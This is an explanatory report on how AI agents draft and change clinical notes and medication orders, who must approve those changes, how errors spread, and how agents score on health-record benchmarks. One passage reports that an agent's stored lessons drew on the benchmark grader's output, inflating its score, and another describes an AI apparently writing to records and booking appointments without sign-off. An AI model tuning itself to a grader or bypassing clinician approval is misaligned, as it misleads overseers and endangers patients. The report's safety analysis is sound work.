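# Human approval of changes that AI agents make to clinical records and medication orders

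## What does it mean for an AI agent to change a clinical record?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps a patient's notes, test results, medication list and orders. An order is an instruction in that record that other people act on, such as to give a drug, change a dose or take blood in the morning. A prescription is an order that goes to a pharmacy. Until recently, a person entered nearly every order and note. The companies that sell EHRs now offer AI software that prepares both, and hospitals have to decide who must approve them before they take effect.

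In this report, an AI agent carries out several steps by calling other software instead of only producing text for a person to read. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it did at least one of four things: work in several steps, each shaping the next; call outside tools or databases; keep track of the task between steps; or coordinate several roles. A model that only answered a medical question did not qualify. Vendors use the word more loosely, and some products sold as agents do little more than turn a recorded conversation into a note. The survey also found that most research on healthcare agents still takes place in benchmarks and controlled tests, so the number of papers is a poor guide to what hospitals use.

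The most important distinction for approval is between reading and writing. An agent reads when it retrieves information from the record, and writes when it adds, alters or removes something in it. Summarising a chart, for example, only involves reading. Preparing an order involves writing, but if the software holds the order until a clinician signs it, the order is only a proposal and does not yet affect the patient's care.

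### The life of an order

Suppose a hospital patient's blood pressure stays high on 10 mg of lisinopril a day, and the doctor wants to try 20 mg. The order passes through six states.

1. Drafted. Someone selects the drug, dose, route, frequency and start time.
2. Pended. That person saves the order without signing it. It now waits in the record, and nobody may carry it out.
3. Signed. A clinician with the authority to prescribe signs. The order becomes active, replaces the 10 mg order, and appears on the pharmacy's and the nurse's lists.
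4. Verified. A pharmacist checks the signed order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and calls the doctor if something looks wrong. In an emergency staff may skip this step.
5. Dispensed. The pharmacy releases the tablets, or a locked cabinet on the ward opens the right drawer.
6. Given. The nurse checks the patient's identity, often by scanning a wristband and the package, gives the tablet and records the time.

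Outside hospital, the signed prescription goes to a pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks it and hands over the drug. The patient takes it at home, usually with no record of each dose. The software also keeps these stages separate. FHIR, a standard for exchanging data between health records and other programs, uses three different kinds of entry for ordering a drug, dispensing it and giving a dose. The order has a status such as draft, active or stopped.

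The pended state existed before AI, and medical students and clinic assistants have long used it to prepare orders for a doctor to sign. Orders drafted by an agent enter the same queue, so vendors can build on an existing approval step. But the signature was designed for doctors checking their own or a colleague's work, and they now have to use it to check a machine's.

### The life of a note

A clinical note records what the patient reported, what the clinician found and what the two of them plan to do. It starts as a draft, which the author then attests to by signing it as a true account of the care. In teaching hospitals, a senior doctor often adds an attestation to a trainee's note. Once attested, the note is final and colleagues rely on it. Anyone who later finds a mistake amends the note with a dated addition or correction, and the original text stays available.

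Oracle (2026), which sells one of the large American health record systems, described the first half of this sequence when it brought its note-drafting agent to emergency departments and inpatient wards in March. The company says the agent combines triage notes, examinations and results discussed during the visit into one draft for the clinician to review, edit and sign.

Notes and orders differ in two ways. Writing "increase lisinopril" in a note doesn't change the dose, because the pharmacy and the nurse work from the order. Notes also lack the check that a pharmacist gives orders, since nobody routinely reviews a note for clinical accuracy once its author has signed it.

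### The kinds of write

An agent with access to the record could make many kinds of changes. The ones below come up most often in discussions of medication and notes.

| Write | Example | What changes in the record |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | Start amoxicillin for a chest infection | A new active order |
| Dose change | Lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg | The old order ends and a new one replaces it |
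| Stop | Discontinue ibuprofen | The drug leaves the active list |
| Renewal | Another 90 days of metformin | The same treatment continues with a new supply |
| Allergy entry | Penicillin, rash | The list against which the software checks later orders |
| Problem entry | Type 2 diabetes | The list of the patient's diagnoses |
| Note text | Summary of today's visit | The narrative that other clinicians read |

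These changes do not all pass through the same checks. An order to stop a medication leaves no package to dispense and no dose to scan, so fewer people handle it after it is signed. Allergy and problem entries often take effect as soon as someone saves them, without being held for a signature or reviewed by a pharmacist. A hospital that requires a signature on every AI-drafted order may therefore still let an AI make other changes to the record without one.

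### Recommending, authorising and carrying out

A doctor who raises a dose to 20 mg will, within a few seconds, judge that the new dose would be better, take responsibility for the change, and enter it in the record so that it takes effect. Because one person usually does all three, clinical software has rarely needed to distinguish these steps. But hospitals sometimes divide them, as when a pharmacist recommends a lower dose, the doctor agrees over the telephone, and a nurse enters the order on the doctor's behalf.

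*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models into four levels by what the system may do. At level 0 it explains general medical facts. At level 1 it extracts and organises information, such as the medication list in a discharge letter. At level 2 it recommends something for a particular patient but may not change the record. At level 3 it plans, calls other software and prepares the action, then stops for a clinician's review. The paper's example of level 3 is an agent that assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off.

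With a level 2 system, the clinician reads advice and must then turn it into an order by hand, which, as Ye and colleagues point out, takes time and risks transcription errors. A level 3 system does this clerical work, so the clinician only has to authorise the order. The technical gate at sign-off is meant to ensure that a person does this.

Software that drafts orders from a recorded conversation may recommend as well as transcribe. If a doctor tells the patient "let's go up to 20 milligrams", the agent only writes down her recommendation. But spoken plans are rarely complete orders, and they tend to leave out the frequency, the quantity or the exact test. Oracle says its order-drafting product completes orders by consulting the patient's earlier orders, the physician's favourites and the organisation's preferences. The agent is recommending any details it takes from those sources, and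 a clinician who remembers making the decision may not notice that she never chose them.

### Degrees of human involvement

People can stay involved in an agent's changes in three main ways.

With approval before each change, often called "human in the loop", a change takes effect only after a clinician accepts it. With review afterwards, or "human on the loop", the agent acts and a person later checks all or a sample of the log of what it did. With supervision of the system as a whole, nobody has to review individual changes. Staff set limits on what the agent may do, monitor its overall figures, and pause it when those figures move away from normal levels.

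*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of an online book for leaders of academic medical centres, suggests one way to match these degrees to kinds of action. Reading the record needs no human approval, and routing a message to a clinical queue may go ahead with optional review. A draft message to a patient needs a clinician's attestation. For a prior authorisation request, which asks an insurer to agree in advance to pay, periodic review by the institution can be enough if the risk is low and staff can shut the agent off. Updating the problem list or medication list, or placing an order, requires explicit approval of each action. The chapter has not been peer reviewed and presents its tiers as illustrative, so it is best read as a working proposal. Its conditions for relying on review afterwards are still useful: the action must be easy to reverse, there must be too many actions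 to approve one by one, and the log must flag unusual actions to someone before they do harm. A medication order will often fail the first condition, because nobody can take back a dose that the patient has swallowed.

Ye and colleagues also limit today's agents to drafting and queuing. They expect that limit to change, and say later systems could carry out low-risk steps that a hospital has approved in advance, under explicit policies and tight access controls. Pilots in Utah are already testing prescription renewals without a clinician's signature on each one.

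The three degrees can also be combined. Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital records software, uses both approval of single changes and supervision of the system. It requires clinicians to review each draft order, and Epic and its customers also track how many changes clinicians make to the drafts, Healthcare Dive reported in February 2026.

### What Oracle's and Epic's products write today

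Almost all public information about these products comes from the companies or from hospitals that have bought them. Their statements are reasonable evidence of what the software is meant to do but weaker evidence of what happens on a ward.

In a press release on 2 February, Oracle (2026) announced that its Clinical AI Agent could draft orders in the United States from the conversation between doctor and patient. The company lists orders for laboratory tests, imaging and other diagnostic studies, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up appointments. Physicians review and approve the drafts. The list does not include changing a dose or stopping a drug, although a new prescription could be used to change a dose. Oracle calls the drafted orders highly accurate but gives no error rate. Ten days later, after a pilot at several NHS trusts, Oracle (2026) released a British version, which it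 announced as a tool for drafting notes.

Oracle later expanded what the agent can prepare. In August 2026 it added dictation, chart review and suggested fee codes, with clinicians keeping the final review (Mboizi, 2026, *Oracle Expands Health Clinical AI Agent With Coding and Chart Review*). The following month it added a function that lets nurses enter structured chart data by voice (TechTarget, *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses*). This is a different kind of change to the record, because the nurse states the facts aloud and the software places them in the right fields. Oracle still plans to add several functions that act more independently, including coordinating referrals and drafting prior authorisations, according to its product page.

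Epic's position is harder to establish, and it matters more because of the company's size. Epic held 43.7% of the American acute-care market in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). When Epic presented Art, its AI assistant for clinicians, in August 2025, it said the tool could complete administrative tasks including "placing orders", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic releases new AI tools*. In a feature list the next month, Epic (2025) used more modest wording, saying that Art would "queue up" orders mentioned during the visit and suggest instructions for completing refill requests.

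In February 2026 Epic launched AI Charting, which records the visit, drafts the note and queues orders based on the conversation. Corey Miller, Epic's vice president of research and development, told Healthcare Dive that providers must review both the note and the suggested orders before the orders are placed. By August the tool was called Chart with Art and, according to Epic, was in use in more than 70 specialties. Fierce Healthcare still described it as preparing material for the clinician to review.

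Hospitals that use Epic describe the same rule for messages. WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St. Louis, says the AI never sends a reply to a patient on its own, and quotes a director there: "There is no automation without clinician approval." Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, says its clinicians also review and edit the notes that Art drafts to explain test results to patients. Neither account covers medication orders.

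The boundary is harder to find outside notes, messages and visit orders. At a trade conference in March 2026, Epic's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, described a tool that reads chest x-ray reports. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* quotes her as saying that when a report recommends follow-up of an incidental finding, the AI can put the finding into the patient's record and schedule the appointment. She mentioned no approval step between the report and the entry. There may well be one that she left out of an interview, but taken at face value, her description means the AI changes the record and books the appointment without anyone signing off on either.

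Calling an AI agent "autonomous" does not show that it changes clinical records. In July, Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) announced that Advocate Health, a large hospital group, was running "autonomous agents" in inpatient pharmacy, built with Epic's tool for making custom agents. According to HLTH (2026), the pharmacy agent reviews the patient's history, medications and progress notes and writes a summary for the pharmacist, who then verifies the order.

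Custom agents make it less likely that one answer will apply to all Epic hospitals. Agent Factory, the Epic tool behind Advocate's agents, lets a hospital assemble agents without writing code, and Epic expects it to be widely available in 2027. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also introduced a way for its agents to perform tasks in other firms' applications. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains how an administrator can connect a general-purpose assistant to a hospital's live Epic system and choose which staff roles and tools the connection covers. What an agent may write will then depend on each hospital's own settings as well as on the vendor's general rule.

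## Why is changing an order or a note riskier than reading one?

When an agent makes a mistake in changing an order or a note, the mistake also reaches people other than the one who asked the agent. A pharmacist, a night nurse and a doctor in another town will treat the entry like any other because they have no reason to suspect it. If the agent only misreads the chart, the mistake reaches the person who asked for the information, who can still doubt it and check the chart again.

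### Other people carry out an order without reconsidering it

A hospital nurse may have dozens of signed orders to carry out in a shift. She doesn't have time to reconsider whether each patient needs each drug, so she takes the signature as evidence that a doctor has already thought about it. The pharmacist checks orders more critically, but usually sees only the record, not the patient, and often can't tell a deliberate, unusual choice from a slip.

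The machines used later in the process check even less. A locked drug cabinet opens for any active order. The bedside barcode scan compares the package with the order, so it catches a nurse who has picked up the wrong tablets. But if the order itself is wrong, the scan still shows a match and the nurse gives the wrong dose.

This division of labour rests on the idea that whoever signed the order also made the decision. That is less certain when an agent drafts the order. The nurse's trust is justified only if the clinician considered the draft before signing it, and nothing on the nurse's screen shows whether the clinician did.

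### An order spreads to other lists and other hospitals

A new order adds a drug to the patient's medication list. The software then checks later prescriptions against that list and warns of dangerous combinations. The discharge letter includes the new entry, and the family doctor's staff copy it into their own system. When the patient asks for more tablets three months later, that entry is the main evidence that she should be taking them.

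A wrongly deleted entry spreads in the same way but is harder to notice. Suppose an agent removes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from the medication list of a patient who still takes it. A doctor who then prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect gets no warning. Restoring the entry corrects the original list, but someone still has to find the copies that lack it.

### Stopping a drug in the record may not stop the supply

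In the United States, a wrong prescription has long been harder to cancel than to send. Sending a prescription to a pharmacy and canceling it require separate electronic messages, and for years many clinics could send only the first.

The Lown Institute's *How a better health record system could reduce medication overload* describes a woman with epilepsy who went into hospital after repeated falls. Her neurologist had stopped one of two duplicate epilepsy drugs in the EHR, but nobody told the pharmacy or the patient, so the pharmacy kept supplying the drug and she kept taking it. The software could have sent a cancellation, but health networks do not always switch that function on, partly because of licence and maintenance fees.

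The function, called CancelRx, sends a stop message over the same network as the original prescription, finds the matching prescription in the pharmacy's software and blocks further supplies. Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*, measured its effect at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system that introduced it in October 2017. They counted a stop as successful if the drug was inactive in the pharmacy's software within 72 hours of a clinician stopping it in the EHR. Just before the change, only about 30% of stops succeeded. Staff could tell the pharmacy only by telephone, fax or a note on another prescription, and no rule required them to do so. When CancelRx began, the success rate rose immediately by about 59 percentage points for ordinary drugs and by more for controlled drugs such as opioids. The gain lasted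 through the following year. The study covered one health system and had no comparison site, but such a large and sudden rise is hard to explain in any other way.

Where prescribers had no function for cancelling a prescription electronically, some typed stop instructions into the free-text fields of new prescriptions. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, searched a national sample of 1.4 million new prescriptions for these instructions. A pharmacist who overlooks one will fill a prescription that was meant to end the treatment.

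In January 2018, only 20.1% of prescribers and 28.6% of pharmacies in Connecticut could use CancelRx, according to the Connecticut Office of Health Strategy (2019). Coverage has grown a great deal since then. Surescripts, which runs the main American prescription network, counted 277.8 million CancelRx requests in 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many cancellations were never sent, or how many requests couldn't be matched to a prescription at the pharmacy. A clinician who sees a drug marked "stopped" in the record still can't be sure that the pharmacy has stopped dispensing it.

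If an agent stops the wrong drug and a clinician signs the change, CancelRx sends the mistaken cancellation to the pharmacy almost immediately. A telephone call would have given the pharmacist a chance to ask why the drug was being stopped.

### Harm can come before anyone looks again

Clinicians who catch their own ordering mistakes tend to do so quickly. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the orders clinicians cancelled within 12 hours were cancelled in the first 30 minutes. After that, a cancellation is more likely to reflect a new test result or a change in the patient than the discovery of a mistake. If an error is still in place after half an hour, the period when the clinician was most likely to notice it has therefore passed.

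The risk of changing an order depends on the drug and the setting. A nurse may give an urgent intravenous drug within minutes of the order being signed. A wrong tablet prescribed at a clinic may take a week to cause harm, but nobody is monitoring the patient during that week.

### A wrong fact in a note becomes evidence

Errors in notes cause harm more slowly than errors in orders, through the people who read and reuse the notes. Clinicians often reuse text from earlier notes when they write new ones. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author's previous notes and half from someone else's.

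Copying a correct statement saves time, but the statement can become wrong as the patient's condition changes. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in a random sample of daily notes by doctors in training at one American intensive care unit. They highlighted the copied text and compared it with the medication record, signed orders, scan reports and specialists' advice. They found 521 errors in the 173 notes they could analyse, and about 86% of the notes contained at least one.

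Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 28% described something that had not happened. One note recorded that the team was withholding quetiapine, a sedating antipsychotic, but the medication record showed that the patient was still getting it. The remaining 11% were statements that had once been true but were now outdated. For example, a copied line about stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, stayed in a note after the team had restarted it. Outdated statements were more common in notes with a higher share of copied text.

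The study relied on one reviewer in one unit and did not measure whether any patient was harmed. Intensive care staff can also see the live medication record, so many of these errors probably misled nobody. The risk is greater when someone elsewhere reads the note and has nothing to compare it with.

A false penicillin allergy leads doctors to prescribe second-choice antibiotics for years, because few people will risk testing whether the allergy is real. A false diagnosis of diabetes can lead to drugs, eye examinations and insurance questions. A wrong dose in a discharge summary can become a real order when the next doctor restarts the patient's "usual" medicines. Even if the author later corrects the original note, the error remains in the notes that others have already copied from it.

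Agents could speed up the cycle in which errors pass from old entries into new ones, because they read existing notes to write new ones. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes systems that continuously take in laboratory values, medication lists and clinical notes, then propose or carry out the next step. If one of those notes contains an old error, an agent may draft an order from it, and the order then looks like independent confirmation of the note. Grattan and colleagues raise a similar concern about documentation software that learns from copied text. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how often it happens.

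### What is known from human order entry

People have entered orders into hospital computers for decades, including some for the wrong patient. Few clinicians report these mistakes, so researchers looked for signs of them in the software's log.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, developed retract-and-reorder, the measure that most later studies use. A computer searches the log for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes. The first order was probably for the wrong patient, and the team telephoned clinicians soon after such events to confirm this. They estimated that clinicians in four hospitals had placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders during 2009, as ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012)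 reports. In a later randomised trial covering 4,028 clinicians and about 3.3 million orders, they found that prompts to confirm or retype the patient's identity substantially reduced these errors.

According to Spector and colleagues, the telephone calls also showed that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the wrong-patient orders. Doctors clicking on the wrong name in a list, which many people had thought was the cause, explained only 10.6%.

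Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, randomised 3,356 clinicians to have either one patient's record open at a time or up to four. The restriction did not reduce wrong-patient orders, although federal guidance had recommended it. However, clinicians who could open four records mostly kept to one when ordering, so the trial had limited power to detect a benefit. Patient photographs look more promising. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024), an observational study in a children's hospital system, found 40% lower odds of retract-and-reorder events when the record included a photo.

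A more recent study by Spector and colleagues covers other kinds of error. Of the 21.4 million orders placed in a large health system in 2018, clinicians cancelled 1.8% within 30 minutes, or more than 1,000 a day. Medication orders made up a quarter of all orders but two thirds of the cancellations, which works out to a cancellation rate of about 4.7%, compared with 0.8% for other orders.

| What changed when the clinician reordered the drug | Medication orders in one year |
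|---|---|
| Dose | 20,153 |
| Frequency | 12,353 |
| Patient | 5,764 |
| Route, such as by mouth or by vein | 5,556 |

Some of these changes did not correct errors. A doctor may change an insulin dose from 29 to 30 units because of what the pharmacy has in stock, whereas a change from 3 to 30 units almost certainly fixes an error. When the researchers telephoned clinicians about 151 suspected frequency errors, 130 (86%) were real.

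The measure counts only near misses caught by the person who made them. It does not count errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones that reach patients. It also excludes computer-generated orders. A hospital that adopts the measure unchanged could miss some of its agents' mistakes if its log labels an agent's draft as computer-generated even after a clinician signs it.

An agent may make fewer mistakes of some kinds than a person, partly because it doesn't get interrupted halfway through an order. But if a clinician starts it in the wrong patient's chart, it can prepare a set of plausible orders there. Finding out how often agents make mistakes requires testing the agents themselves, because human error rates can't answer that question.

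### Errors that the software makes easier

Order-entry software eliminated illegible handwriting but introduced new mistakes. *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (Koppel and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known account. The study included a survey, conducted between 2002 and 2004, of 261 doctors in training at one teaching hospital (88% of those who used the system), as well as five focus groups, interviews with 32 staff and observation of people at work.

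Researchers identified 22 ways in which a medication-ordering system made errors more likely. It split a patient's drugs across several screens, so doctors could not see them all together. Doctors also mistook a display of the pharmacy's stock for guidance on dosing. About three quarters of those surveyed had seen each of the highlighted problems, which suggested that these problems occurred at least weekly.

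American Medical News (2005) reported that critics replied that the software dated from the late 1960s and the hospital had since abandoned it. The study also recorded risks that staff described rather than injuries to patients. It can't supply an error rate for modern systems, but its central observation that the way software presents an order affects what people order has held up.

Later studies suggest that an ordering system can either increase or reduce errors. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* reviewed 35,260 medication orders for children before and after a hospital moved from paper to computers. In the first 70 days after the move, procedural errors fell by about a third and the overall rate of clinical errors barely changed, but errors with the potential to harm a child rose by 62%. In a randomised user test, *Comparing safety, performance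 and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, 28.3% of orders contained an error under current practice, compared with 6.6% with a tool that organised prescribing around the reason for treatment. The difference is large, though the test was a simulation with only 120 orders in each group.

The doctors in Koppel's study misread a screen and then chose a dose themselves. An agent that drafts a complete order has more influence, because the doctor starts with a dose the agent has already filled in.

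### High-alert drugs

Some drugs leave much less room for error than others. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, keeps lists of these "high-alert medications". Its *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines them as drugs with a heightened risk of significant harm when used in error. ISMP lists a drug because of the harm a mistake can do to the patient, even if mistakes with it are no more common than with other drugs.

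ISMP revises its hospital list using surveys, error reports and expert review, and publishes a separate list for community settings. Health systems adapt these lists. Health PEI's *High-Alert Medication List* (2026), from the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island, includes anaesthetics, injected anticoagulants such as heparin, and oral ones such as warfarin and apixaban. Anticoagulants slow blood clotting, so too high a dose can cause a fatal bleed, and too low a dose can allow a clot that leads to a stroke.

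ISMP advises hospitals to standardise how staff order and store high-alert drugs, limit access to them, and add alerts and other backups. The same thinking applies to agents, since one dosing error in a thousand may be acceptable for antihistamines but not for heparin. But a list of drugs is an incomplete guide to risky changes because it doesn't cover what the agent does with the drug. Stopping a drug that isn't on the list, such as an epilepsy medicine, can be more dangerous than renewing one that is.

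### One wrong dose, from draft to bleed

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman is taking apixaban for a blood clot in her leg. The usual dose is 10 mg twice a day for seven days, then 5 mg twice a day. She goes home on her second day of treatment. An agent drafts the discharge prescription from her current hospital order and writes 10 mg twice a day for 30 days, omitting the reduction to 5 mg.

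1. The draft. The drug and the patient are right, and the dose is right for that day. A fixed template containing both phases of treatment would prevent the error here.
2. The signature. The doctor sees the dose that she ordered herself the day before. She can stop the error if she reads the duration as well as the dose.
3. The pharmacy. No maximum-dose alert fires, because 10 mg twice a day is a legitimate dose. The pharmacist has a better clue in the quantity: 120 tablets of 5 mg, when a correct 30-day supply would be about 70.
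4. The discharge summary. It repeats "apixaban 10 mg twice daily", and the family doctor's staff copy that into their own record. Someone who compares the dose with the date of the clot can still catch it.
5. Day 8. She should now halve the dose, but the label gives her no reason to. No nurse is there to scan anything. A follow-up telephone call could stop the error, and so could the patient, if someone in hospital had explained the plan.
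6. Day 15. She goes to a clinic with heavy bruising. The doctor finds the mistake, stops the old prescription and orders the correct dose. The stop has to reach the pharmacy, and someone has to tell her what to do with the roughly 70 tablets still in her bottle.

The prescription is wrong, but every dose she takes in the first week is correct, so neither her symptoms nor her blood tests can reveal the error. All four professional checks take place during that week. By the time the error starts to affect her, the only routine safeguards left are a telephone call and her own understanding of the treatment.

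If she has no bruising, the mistake can last longer. When she requests a renewal near the end of the month, an agent that prepares it from the medication list will find 10 mg twice a day. A hospital entered that dose, and it matches the one in her family doctor's record.

### Reading and waiting also cause harm

Reading a record is still risky, because it can breach a patient's privacy without changing anything, and a disclosure cannot be undone. An agent with access to every chart in a hospital could expose far more of them than one curious employee could. Writing can also breach privacy. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* warned that text pasted into the wrong chart can let one patient see another's confidential information.

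A faulty read can also cause a faulty write. If an agent summarises a chart and leaves out a kidney problem, the doctor may prescribe a normal dose of a drug that the patient can't clear. The agent changed nothing, and the doctor made a considered decision based on bad information. A hospital that examines only its agents' writes would record this as a human error.

The strongest objection to strict control of writes is that patients are also harmed when a needed change isn't made. The woman with epilepsy fell because a correct decision to stop a drug never took effect. Thongprayoon and colleagues argue that AI has done little for kidney patients so far because predictions rarely lead to coordinated action, while many patients are still diagnosed late and have poorly controlled risk factors. A draft that waits four days for a signature can leave a patient untreated for that long, and for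 some drugs a gap is as dangerous as a wrong dose.

Reviewers need to weigh the harm from wrong changes against the harm from late or missing ones, and the balance depends on the type of change. A high dose of heparin usually justifies a few minutes' delay for a careful check, but delay may be the larger risk when the order is for another month of a blood pressure tablet that the patient has taken safely for years.

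### Grading changes by risk

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, write that agents need limits on what they may do, a record of their actions and a way to recover from errors. Recovery depends on whether staff can undo a change and how long they have before it hurts someone. These two factors and the severity of the possible harm give a rough way to rank changes by risk.

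The grades below are judgments based on how each change takes effect, because none of the studies above compared harm across types of change. They run roughly from most to least dangerous. Risk also depends on the patient, since a dose change that is routine for a healthy adult can be serious for someone with failing kidneys.

| Write | Severity if wrong | Reversibility | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
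| Start or increase a high-alert drug | High: major bleeding, dangerously low blood sugar | Staff can cancel the order but can't take back a dose | Minutes to days |
| Stop an essential drug, such as an anticoagulant or epilepsy medicine | High: clot, stroke, seizure | Good until the patient misses doses | Hours to weeks |
| Remove a true allergy | High: severe reaction with no warning beforehand | Easy to restore, but few people notice a missing entry | Whenever someone next prescribes the drug |
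| Start another drug or change its dose | Usually moderate | Good before the pharmacy supplies it; afterwards someone must reach the patient | Hours to weeks |
| Add a false diagnosis | Moderate: unnecessary or unsuitable treatment | Poor once other records hold copies | Weeks to years |
| Add a false allergy | Low to moderate: second-choice treatment | Poor, because clinicians hesitate to delete allergies | Months to years |
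| Put a wrong statement in a note | Usually low; high if it concerns a drug, dose or plan | The author can amend the note but not the copies | Hours to years |
| Renew a long-standing drug unchanged | Usually low; higher if the patient is overdue for monitoring | Good for supplies not yet collected | Weeks to months |

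## How often do AI agents get record changes wrong in tests?

In tests published in mid-2026 that used simulated records, the best models failed about 6% of short tasks with explicit instructions. Even the best model failed more than half of the long tasks modelled on a doctor's work. Error rates on real wards may be quite different. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies in *Agentic AI in medicine* and found that most research on medical agents still takes place outside hospital wards.

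### Short tasks with explicit instructions

Most work in this area builds on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 test tasks that Stanford researchers released in 2025. Clinicians wrote the tasks, which are variations on ten types. The agent works in a simulated health record that uses the FHIR data standard. Some tasks only query the record, such as finding a patient's latest potassium level. Others require an action. For example, if the potassium is low, the agent has to order a replacement dose, calculated from a rule in the instructions, and a blood test for 8 a.m. the next day.

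The agent gets one attempt at each task. A program then compares its answer, and any order it tried to place, with the expected result. There is no partial credit, so an agent that spots a low potassium level but orders the wrong dose fails the task.

In the first round of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best of the 12 models, completing 69.67% of the tasks. It succeeded on about 85% of the queries but only 54% of the actions. These scores are out of date because models have improved and because the first agents had to access the record by writing raw web requests, which often contained syntax errors.

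In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues replaced the raw requests with ready-made tools, added a calculator and told the agent to plan before acting. With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the success rate on the original tasks rose to 91%, and to 98% when the agent also kept written lessons from tasks it had failed.

The gain from 91% to 98% overstates how much the agent improved, because the lessons drew on the scoring program's output. They covered what the program would mark correct as well as how to do the work. For example, one task was to order a new test of long-term blood sugar if the last one was more than a year old. The instructions didn't cover patients who had never had the test, and one lesson was to order it for them too. On 300 new tasks, the agent scored 88.67%, failing 34.

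For models from 2026, *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. The researchers work for Actava AI, whose own medical model, Cura 1T, came first with 94.0%, a lead over Claude of one task out of 300. The company ran the tests with its own software and used benchmark scores to decide which rounds of training to keep, which favours its model.

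OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the best current agents may fail fewer of these tasks. Actava's paper identifies faulty writes as the main cause of failure, but it gives only overall scores, so it is unclear whether agents still do worse on actions than on queries.

### Long tasks

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks that are longer than placing a single order. The tasks are built from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The agent has to search the patient's record, interpret what it finds, order drugs or tests, and write up the plan. Each task takes an average of 27 calls to the record software.

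MedAgentBench checks the order that an agent tries to send. PhysicianBench lets the agent place the order and then checks whether the record contains the right drug, dose and frequency. Another language model grades much of the reasoning and the written notes against a rubric. An agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task, and tasks average nearly seven checkpoints.

GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%. Three of the models appear in both sets of results:

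| Model | Short tasks (MedAgentBench, Actava's tests) | Long tasks (PhysicianBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% |

Gemini did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the short tasks and far worse on the long ones. Different teams ran the two tests with different software, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a hospital would be unwise to choose an agent for complicated work just on the basis of how well it handles simple orders.

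Liu and colleagues ran each task three times, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 28% of them. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, its 46.3% success rate per attempt would have led to three successes on only about 10% of tasks (0.463 × 0.463 × 0.463). So it completes some tasks reliably and repeatedly fails others. This would help a hospital decide what to delegate if staff could tell beforehand which tasks it completes reliably.

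Not every failed task involved a dangerous order. Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more closely and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent took broadly the right approach but left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

### MIRA: an emergency department in a sandbox

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested an agent called MIRA on 574 whole emergency visits from a Boston hospital's records, covering eight diagnoses such as appendicitis, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. A second AI system plays the patient and answers questions from the notes of the real case. MIRA interviews it, orders tests and receives the real patient's results. It then makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, requests procedures and arranges admission. MIRA works in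 a sandbox, a closed record system from which no order can reach a real patient.

Doctors worked through 311 of the cases under the same conditions. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 87.8% of them, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a second group, mostly doctors in training. MIRA also requested 53.5% of the procedures in the original records, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians. But the doctors had to type questions to a simulated patient and order blood tests one by one instead of in the usual panels, so the results are weak evidence of how MIRA would compare with doctors at work.

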